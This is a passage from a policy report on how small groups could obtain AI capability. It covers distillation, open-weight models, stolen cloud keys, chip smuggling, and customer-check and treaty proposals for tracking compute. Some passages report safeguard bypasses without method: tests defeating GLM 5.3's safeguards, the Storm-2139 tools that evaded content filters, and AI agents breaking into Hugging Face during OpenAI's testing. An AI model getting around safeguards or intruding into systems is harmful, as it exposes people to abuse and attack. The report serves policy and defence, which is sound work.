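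6 × (32×10⁹) × (4×10⁹) ≈ 7.7×10²⁰ FLOP,

which eight H100s could do in about three days at 40 percent of peak speed. The developer must also pay the stronger model to write the text, or run it. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes compute several times more effective, though not ten times. It works much better for narrow skills than for general ability, and a small group may want only one skill. However, a student model seldom surpasses its teacher by imitation alone. For long tasks, such as building an exploit, developers usually also need reinforcement learning.

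Several developments would widen the lag. American companies are building data centres that their Chinese rivals can't match while export controls limit the rivals' supply of chips. If leading companies keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers, nobody else can distil them. Those companies can also use more copies of better models for their own research. The lag would also grow if fewer developers published their weights. Meta long argued for open models but then planned a closed one, and Alibaba has moved in the same direction. Smuggled or rented chips, or better Chinese ones, would narrow the lag.

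### Models that fit on one graphics card

Even at 4 bits per parameter, GLM 5.3 needs almost twelve times the memory of a single gaming card. The models that fit on one card are weaker, but they have improved quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that they matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Newer scores suggest that the lag was still about this long in early 2026. Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, from February 2026, takes up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits easily. The hosted version scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 142.0 a year earlier, and OpenAI's o3 reached 147.3 in April 2025, which puts the small model 10 to 12 months behind. Given the margin of error on its score, the true lag could be anywhere from about six months to more than a year.

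In ordinary use the lag is probably longer. Developers know which benchmarks people look at, and Epoch AI warns that makers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Small models also have less room for facts, so they can imitate a way of solving problems without knowing as much about the world. The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 show how much the choice of test matters. These are the percentages of correct answers:

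| Model | MATH (competition problems) | AIME (a harder mathematics contest) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter version, which would fit on an ordinary laptop, scores nearly as well as the original on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA. A group that chose a small model by its best benchmark could find it much less capable than expected, particularly in a field such as biology that requires a lot of specialised knowledge.

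### The argument over publishing weights

Defenders of open models can cite a case in which such a model helped the victim of an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Its staff used GLM 5.2 to analyse the attack because closed models refused to help. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

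Open weights have other uses that closed models can't fully serve. A hospital or bank can keep its data on its own machines, and no provider can change or withdraw the model it depends on. Researchers can study the model's internal workings. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, found more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights. AISI does some of its safety research on open models. Defenders can also look for software flaws at scale. SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai and Chinese security teams used GLM 5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981.

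Critics reply that attackers benefit more. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web, calls Delangue's argument overstated and thinks developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't replace its systems that quickly. Criminals were interested in GLM models even before GLM 5.3. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM 5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

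Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. GLM 5.3's safeguards were already weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for giving capable models to defenders, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at security exploits. Registration could provide much of the same benefit if it is quick and the companies don't turn away legitimate defenders. However, a victim can't wait for approval during an attack, and a small organisation abroad may never get it.

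The Firefox experiment shows a limit to what better defensive AI can do. Mozilla had already found and fixed the flaws in the patch gap, and users were vulnerable only because the fixes hadn't reached them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Browser makers can do that more easily than hospitals or factories, so the same open model could be a manageable problem for Firefox but a serious one for older systems. The researchers make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

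### One copy or a thousand

Downloading a model gives a group the same abilities as anyone else who has the file, but the amount of work it can get done still depends on its hardware. While an AI agent works, the machine stores intermediate results for every token the agent has read or written. With the design that SemiAnalysis describes, that is 576 numbers in each of GLM 5.3's 78 layers. At two bytes per number, each token takes

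576 × 78 × 2 ≈ 90,000 bytes.

An agent working with 100,000 tokens of text therefore needs 9 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has 263 gigabytes left after loading the 4-bit model, enough for 29 such agents. A thousand agents would need 35 servers, or 280 H100s, which would cost about $9.5 million at the release price. At the same ratio, OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 could run about six million agents. These figures are rough, and each agent would slow down as more shared a server.

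Hosting companies offer a much cheaper way to run many agents. AISI estimates that one of its long simulated attacks, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM 5.2 at Z.ai's prices, so a thousand attempts would cost $46,000. But a group that uses a host gives up the privacy that made downloading the weights attractive.

Extra compute helps most when a task divides into many separate parts, such as searching hundreds of programs for flaws or writing to thousands of fraud victims, and less with a single hard problem. On ExploitGym, tripling GLM 5.3's time limit from two to six hours per task raised the number of exploits it completed by 24 percent, from 105 to 130. In one of AISI's simulated networks, GLM 5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

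Speed matters too. If most of a 12-hour job consists of generating text at 115 tokens a second, a workstation generating ten a second would need almost six days. If the target is updated weekly, it might have changed by then.

A small group can still do a lot of damage with one copy of the model, because a single exploit can work against everyone who runs the vulnerable software. Finding such an exploit might take a rented server and a few thousand dollars. A group that wants to attack many kinds of software at once, or run large-scale fraud without a hosting company watching, needs hundreds of advanced chips, which it may be unable to buy openly.

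## Stolen cloud accounts and smuggled chips

A group that can't buy or rent computing power openly might steal it or pay smugglers for it, and criminals have done both. In 2024 a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold access to AI services through accounts stolen from Microsoft's customers. US prosecutors have since brought several cases over Nvidia chips smuggled to China. The stolen accounts let people use finished models, while the largest shipments of chips could have trained new ones.

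### Storm-2139

A business that uses OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, receives a secret 52-character key that works much like a password. In late July 2024, according to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make images that its rules forbid. The keys belonged to several businesses, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft doesn't know how the thieves got all of them, but its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that they collected publicly exposed login details.

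The network's creators wrote software that let people who couldn't program use a stolen key and helped them get around the content filters. Its providers sold access to the software at various prices, with detailed instructions. Its users made thousands of prohibited images with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Some members also had stolen access to AI services from Google and other companies.

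In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, under laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. The court let Microsoft seize a website essential to the operation. After the court unsealed the case in January, members of the operation began blaming one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to inform on the rest.

The following month Microsoft named four people it considers central to the network: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the US and abroad.

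Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases up to June 2026, says the seizure cut off the network's income. It mentions arrests or prison sentences in some other cases, but none in this one.

The complaint says only that the stolen services were worth more than $5,000, an amount chosen to meet a legal threshold, and doesn't measure how much computing the network stole. The images alone would not have needed much hardware. If there were 10,000 of them and each took an H100 a full minute to generate, a single chip could have made them all in a week.

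The sender of an email to Microsoft's lawyers made a much larger claim, that one of the network's services had more than 3,500 users and that the operation might have stolen millions of dollars from Azure. The sender was accusing other people in the network, so the claim may be exaggerated. At CoreWeave's list price, $1 million would rent about 20 H100-equivalents for a year, enough to run two copies of GLM 5.3.

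A thief with a stolen key can get answers from a model but doesn't control the chips it runs on, and so can't use the key to train a model from scratch. Azure also lets customers fine-tune existing models, which means training them a little further on the customer's own data. A thief might be able to do this too, but the fine-tuned model would stay on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft doesn't accuse the network of trying to fine-tune models.

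For a terrorist group, a stolen account would mainly provide a false identity. Boko Haram's AI units already switched accounts when a chatbot refused to help, and a supply of stolen keys would make accounts easier to replace. The group would still have little privacy. Microsoft stores requests and answers for up to 30 days unless it has exempted the customer, and its staff can read any that its software flags. The network's server also logged users' requests, so a group would have had to trust the criminals who sold it access.

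### The Houston smuggling case

The best-documented recent prosecution for smuggling AI chips is in Houston, where Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

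The US attorney told reporters that Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). More than $50 million of its funding came from China. According to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026), it bought chips from a supplier in North Carolina and sent them abroad with paperwork that disguised the goods and the recipients. The chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other places that the Department of Justice doesn't name.

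Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large IT company in Beijing, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that each conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. The Wire China reported in March 2026 that both had pleaded not guilty and would face a jury in Houston. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court had set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

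The Department of Justice does not say how many chips were involved, but $160 million would buy about 4,700 at the H100's release price of $34,000. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same speed, so the total is also roughly 4,700 H100-equivalents. Some of the chips never reached their buyers, because the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

Other cases range from much smaller to several times larger. In Florida, prosecutors accuse a company called Janford Realtor of exporting 400 A100s, an older chip about a third as fast as the H100. In Los Angeles, prosecutors accuse Earthmade Computer of smuggling $300 million worth of servers.

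The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro, an American company that is not a defendant. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers reached China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that a broker, Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty. Wally Liaw, one of Super Micro's founders, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. A third defendant is still at large.

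The table shows estimates of how long the chips in each shipment would take to repeat Marin's largest training run or a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP, if they ran at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Case | Chips or servers | Rough H100-equivalents | Marin's run | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | 130 | 18 months | 600 years |
| Hao Global | $160 million | 4,700 | 15 days | 17 years |
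| Earthmade | $300 million | 8,800 | 8 days | 9 years |
| Super Micro | $510 million | 15,000 | 5 days | 5 years |

The chip counts in the last three rows are calculated as if all the money went on H100s at their release price. This overstates the number of chips because servers have other expensive parts, but some of the servers contained newer chips that provide more computing per dollar. A server count gives a rough check on the Super Micro figure. In August 2025 the company's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, which prosecutors say were dummies standing in for equipment already sent to China. At eight chips each, the real servers would have held about 17,000 chips.

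Every one of these shipments would be more than enough to run a model. The 400 A100s would fill 50 servers, each able to hold a copy of GLM 5.3 if the chips were the version with 80 gigabytes of memory. The same 400 chips could adapt an existing 32-billion-parameter model in about four hours by training it on 4 billion tokens of a stronger model's text, as in the distillation example. Training a new model of Covenant-72B's size would take them about three and a half months. None of the shipments would be enough to train a frontier model in any useful time.

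### Who bought the chips

The known buyers were mostly companies. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, reports that Hao Global sold to Chinese businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a wider trade in which front companies supply advanced chips to banned Chinese companies, while Russia gets mostly ordinary microcontrollers. Some Chinese-owned companies in the US have also leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). None of these accounts identifies a terrorist group as a buyer.

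The Houston case shows that a few private individuals with a shell company can obtain thousands of restricted chips. They needed no help from inside Nvidia, and their business didn't have to look very convincing. In the Florida case, the supposed estate agency, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. Aum Shinrikyo sold computers, which would have given it a much more believable cover.

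But the smugglers were only middlemen for customers who provided tens of millions of dollars and presumably had somewhere to install the chips and engineers to run them. A terrorist group would have to supply the money, site and engineers itself. It might also have trouble finding a middleman, because someone willing to break export rules for a Chinese company may not risk a terrorism charge.

Many groups wouldn't need a smuggler. Export controls restrict where chips can go, so a front company in a country where the sale is legal could order a server. The law can also change quickly. The Wire China notes that on the day the Department of Justice announced the Houston case, the US government was moving to allow exports to China of the same model as many of the smuggled chips.

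The lack of known terrorist buyers is good evidence that terrorists have not obtained large shipments of chips, which need many people and leave financial records. It is much weaker evidence about small shipments, because investigators can easily miss a single server with eight chips, which is enough to run GLM 5.3.

### How a cloud company could check its customers

Renting chips is easier than smuggling them. But a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip it has shipped. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, therefore proposed that the US government make cloud companies check the identity of large customers, as banks have to. They pointed out that export controls covered the chips but not their use over the internet, which left an opening for foreign militaries and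 "non-state actors of concern".

Under their proposal, a check would work roughly like this:

1. The cloud company adds up the chip-hours each customer uses and converts them into FLOP. A customer approaching a set threshold has to pass the check before it can continue.
2. The customer provides its registration documents, address, tax number and a list of directors. It also identifies everyone who owns at least 25 percent of it or has substantial control, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers.
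3. The cloud company compares these details with government registers and sanctions lists.
4. The customer explains what it wants the computing power for, and the cloud company looks into anyone who will be subletting it.
5. The cloud company looks for warning signs, such as money from an unclear source or a request for far more computing than leading models need. It reports high-risk customers to the government and turns away those that the rules exclude.
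6. It keeps records and continues to watch for changes. If a customer said it would only run finished models but its usage looks like training, the company investigates.

Hao Global would probably have failed such a check, because it had almost no assets and had received more than $50 million from China. Asking the same questions could also help chip sellers.

Azure already required customers to give accurate names and contact details, and it restricted who could use OpenAI's models. Storm-2139 got around these rules by using stolen accounts whose real owners had met them. Preventing this requires better protection of access keys and monitoring for unusual use.

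The threshold is a bigger obstacle to stopping small groups. Egan and Heim suggested starting checks at about the computing used to train GPT-4, roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Marin's largest run used an eighth of that and Covenant-72B about a fortieth, so neither would have triggered a check. The proposal also doesn't cover inference, so a group could rent a server to run GLM 5.3 without reaching the threshold.

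Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and that their scheme wouldn't catch these models. They argue that checking everyone would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. Limiting the checks is reasonable for monitoring frontier developers, but it means the scheme would do little about most groups that might want to misuse a model.

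A customer could also split a project among several accounts or cloud companies to stay below the threshold. Bank customers split cash transactions in the same way when US banks had to report those above $10,000, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Cloud companies could catch some split projects by comparing records, although US competition law may limit what rivals can share.

### What the law requires

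In January 2024, the US government proposed a rule for cloud companies. According to the law firm Blank Rome, it would require the companies and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities, let the Commerce Department restrict access for certain foreign people or countries, and require the companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, presented the rule as a way to keep foreign hackers off American cloud services.

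The rule was still not final in May 2026, according to VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, so US cloud companies had no general duty under it to identify the people who rent their chips. American sanctions law already forbids these companies to serve listed terrorist groups, but a company that doesn't know who its customers are may break that law without realising it. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop, supply or use AI systems, and has no equivalent rule for companies that rent out chips.

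The proposed rule is in some ways better suited to detecting small groups than Egan and Heim's scheme. Its identity check has no minimum amount of computing, so even a foreign group renting one server would have to give a name. However, the rule is aimed at foreign customers, and Hao Global and Janford Realtor were registered in Texas and Florida. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot subscription either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule covers services on which customers can run software they choose.

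Covering small customers also makes the rule expensive. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues call the duties "potentially burdensome" and note that the definition of a cloud service is broad enough to include companies that only speed up or route internet traffic. US banks and other financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect their own version to cost much less because it would involve only a few rich companies and their largest customers, but that argument doesn't apply to a rule that covers every foreign account.

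Privacy makes it harder to check what cloud customers do than who they are. Cloud companies already count chip-hours to calculate bills, and customers already give their banks the kind of ownership details an identity check would require. But some cloud services encrypt a customer's work so that even the cloud company can't see it, and many businesses pay for this. A group with a plausible front company could say it was analysing medical images, and the cloud company could check that claim only against the pattern of chip use.

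The proposed rule would cover foreign cloud companies that resell American services, but not those that own their chips and operate independently, so a customer turned away in the US could go to an independent company abroad. Egan and Heim argue that checks on cloud customers would need international cooperation similar to that in banking, where the Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and lists countries that don't meet them.

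The US has some influence over foreign cloud companies because they need American chips. VOVE ID reports that by January 2026 the Commerce Department had made customer checks a condition of its export licences for advanced chips. In November 2026 the department announced that shipments of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur may therefore have to check its customers before it can expand, though the new licences do not affect chips already there.

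## A draft treaty on AI chips: could a group hide a large cluster?

Export licences and customer checks apply when somebody buys or rents chips. Some researchers want governments to go further and track every large cluster of AI chips for as long as the chips work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for this. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published the draft agreement in November 2025.

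Superintelligence means AI that is much better than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think it could wipe out humanity if companies build it with anything like today's methods, so they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents it until researchers know how to make it safe. No government has adopted their draft treaty, and they concede the political will doesn't exist yet. The treaty is meant to stop every unauthorised project on Earth, so it has to cover small groups too, although terrorists aren't their main concern.

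### The limits

| Limit | Level | Rule above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training is illegal |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Post-training is illegal, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | The developer's government must report the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
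| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents, in speed or in memory | The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor |

Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues chose low limits. The Strict Threshold is slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10²⁴ FLOP. This leaves some room for better methods, which produce more capable models with the same compute. The limit on post-training is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they might stop anyone from greatly improving them. The Monitored Threshold is 10²² FLOP, which hobbyists are unlikely to reach by accident, and models trained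 with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, if they use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed. With 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak, they would take 18 days and five years, respectively. Few individuals own 16 H100s, because together they cost around $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, though Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to fall to eight H100s.

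Under these rules, Marin's largest run would have been illegal, and Covenant-72B would have needed the inspectors' approval. A single server with eight B200s, the minimum for joining Covenant's run, would count as a covered cluster. But a server with eight H100s is below the limit, so a group could legally run GLM 5.3 on it without monitoring. The group could also train a 32-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. That is 13 times as much text as it took to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

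### Tracking chips and catching buyers

Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. This looks feasible because so few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could write chips off and secretly repair them.

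Chips that people already own are harder to track. The draft requires owners to report every covered cluster, and governments would compare the reports with several years of sales records. Officials would interview people who build, supply and run data centres, including the technicians who install the cooling. Governments could also pay owners to move their chips into monitored buildings.

Scher and colleagues suggest sting operations specifically to stop non-state groups from collecting chips. Police officers would pose as buyers or sellers, or infiltrate smuggling networks. Stings probably wouldn't expose a government's own secret project, since its police wouldn't be trying to catch it. Tracking software on the chips would also work better against private groups than against states, which have the expertise to defeat it. But today's chips don't have this software, and an owner could refuse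 to install it.

The search would start with the largest clusters. Authorities would have one day to register those above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. Each deadline is about how long a cluster of that size would take to finish an illegal training run.

### Are chips like uranium?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more concerned with terrorism. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that large states can deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. They think threats work less well on "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, so they want governments to limit what these actors can obtain and to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

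A seller would need a licence that names the chips and their recipient. Owners would have to report every resale or move, and officials would visit to check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. Cameras that reveal tampering, which nuclear inspectors already use, would monitor the chips between visits.

The analogy works well for the supply of chips, because both chips and enriched uranium are physical goods that inspectors can count and that are extremely hard to make. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN's scientific advisers, makes much the same case for monitoring AI through chips as Sastry and colleagues did. Chips are easier to control than uranium in two respects. Manufacturers can design a chip to check its own location and switch itself off in the wrong country. Chips also become outdated within a few years, while a stolen stock of uranium remains dangerous.

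Enriched uranium has few ordinary uses, and international inspectors can cover the world's declared nuclear sites, which number just over 700. Banks, hospitals, universities and film studios, however, all have good reasons to buy AI chips. A strict licence system would mostly inconvenience such buyers, and a front company could pass for one of them.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also depends on physics and changes little, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. This correlation supports controlling chips at any given time, but Marin's Snowball beat an older Marin model trained with ten times as much compute.

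The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a published model can be copied at almost no cost, while each new bomb needs more uranium. Controls on chips therefore do little to keep a group from using a published model. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, since they also want developers to protect their weights and build safeguards into their models.

### What size of cluster can governments find?

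Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found that this is true only of large ones. Their July 2026 study for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, examines eight proposals for enforcing an AI treaty and the cluster size at which each method stops working. Four of the proposals limit the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues' limit is the lowest, and the other three are 10 to 1,000 times higher.

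Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to control chips they know about, because inspectors can cut the power to a building. They also expect governments to be able to track new chips, because so few factories make them. As clusters get smaller, governments first lose the ability to find chips that somebody has already hidden.

Cooling equipment makes a data centre recognisable from above. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary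 air conditioning. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

Electricity records have similar limits. Cold stores, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners use power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other American businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. A group with its own generators wouldn't appear in a utility's records.

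The table shows what a hidden cluster of each size could do. It assumes that every H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that for 100 days without a break, so the largest possible run is

number of chips × 4×10¹⁴ × 8.64×10⁶ seconds ≈ number of chips × 3.5×10²¹ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Largest run in 100 days | Comparison | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
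| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | 3.5×10²³ FLOP | Three-quarters of Covenant-72B | Sales records, stings, informants |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 times Marin's largest run | Sales records, interviews, inspections, and satellites only with luck |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP | Nearly twice GPT-4 | Satellite images of the cooling equipment, electricity records |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP | A third of a large frontier run in late 2026 | All of these, plus power lines, building permits and news reports |

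The lower power figures are based on about a kilowatt per chip, as in Koopmanschap and Barten, and the higher ones on 1.5 kilowatts per chip, to allow for extra network and server equipment. A cluster of newer, more efficient chips would be easier to hide. If the chips used 8-bit numbers and ran at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, each run could be two and a half times as large.

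Satellites are therefore best at detecting the clusters that a terrorist group is least likely to have. At the H100's release price, 10,000 chips cost $340 million and 100,000 cost $3.4 billion. A group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could more easily afford 1,000 chips, a cluster that satellites would probably miss.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for detecting a cluster at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure rests mainly on one piece of public research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller clusters, and an operator who tries to hide could conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

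### A million missing chips

Records of who bought the chips give an upper limit on how many somebody could be hiding. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers look for data centres in news reports and satellite images, then check permits and company disclosures. They have located facilities that hold about 15 percent of the chips, although they looked only for the largest sites.

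A million chips in one place could finish a run of 3.5×10²⁷ FLOP, several times the size of a large frontier run, in 100 days. But they would cost $34 billion, and there is no reason to think one owner has them all. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so many of the missing chips may be in ordinary use at Chinese companies. The limit is more useful for judging what a hostile state could hide than what a small group could, because a thousand chips are a thousandth of the missing million and nobody would notice their absence from the totals.

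A hidden cluster could also be underwater, where satellites can't see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that only a rich state could train a frontier model this way. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had an interruption about every three hours, and many common faults need a technician to replace a part. Teague and colleagues think it would be much easier to disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building.

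### Insiders who report a hidden site

Insiders can betray a secret AI project, just as they can a legitimate company. The project needs people to sell it chips, wire the building, install the cooling and keep the machines running, and any of them could tell the authorities. Such tips matter most for clusters too small for satellites to find.

The draft agreement would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and researchers who report violations, along with their families. Governments would have to offer them confidential ways to report, forbid retaliation and grant them asylum if they needed it. A contract that required silence would have no legal force. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear safeguards system has no such protection, so an informant whose own government retaliates may have no one to go to for help. They also consider paying informants but worry that governments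 would see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect both to be effective and note their long history. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less sure. They call these programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think their success depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

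The number of people makes a large difference. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of reporting the site, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2 percent, the chance is about 18 percent with ten people, as many as Marin had on its full-time staff, and 98 percent with 200. The 2 percent is only an example, and members of a sect don't make independent decisions. Aum's secrecy also kept the number of possible informants low.

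But even a very loyal group usually needs outsiders. It can't make its own chips, and it may have to hire an electrician or order a large air conditioner. Today an outsider who saw a room full of servers would have no reason to call the police, because owning them is legal. Under the draft agreement, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to register them, so a supplier could ask for proof of registration and report a customer who had none.

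### Intrusion, and how much time it buys

These controls would affect far more people than the few who might misuse AI. Many university laboratories and small companies own more than 16 H100s. Inspectors would see the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and governments would interview AI researchers and track where they work. The draft also bans research into better training methods, more efficient chips and ways to train across scattered sites, since Covenant-72B's method would otherwise make small clusters more useful. It also bans funding, teaching and publishing such work.

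Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that a government could abuse these powers. They argue that superintelligence would be worse, because it could give a handful of people control over everyone else. That is a serious argument for anyone who thinks superintelligence is close, but a much weaker one for someone worried only about terrorists, since terrorists are unlikely to build superintelligence and the controls would restrict everyone.

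Narrower rules would intrude less. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban and ranks them by weighing benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. But a rule for large projects would miss most of what a terrorist group could afford, as would Egan and Heim's threshold for customer checks.

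The controls would also stop working once small clusters are enough to do serious harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, governments would have to look for clusters a third the size each year, and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

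They reply that the controls provide extra time, and that the ban on research extends it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today, about the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. The table shows how long it would be before smaller clusters were enough.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 1,000 are enough after | 100 are enough after | 16 are enough after |
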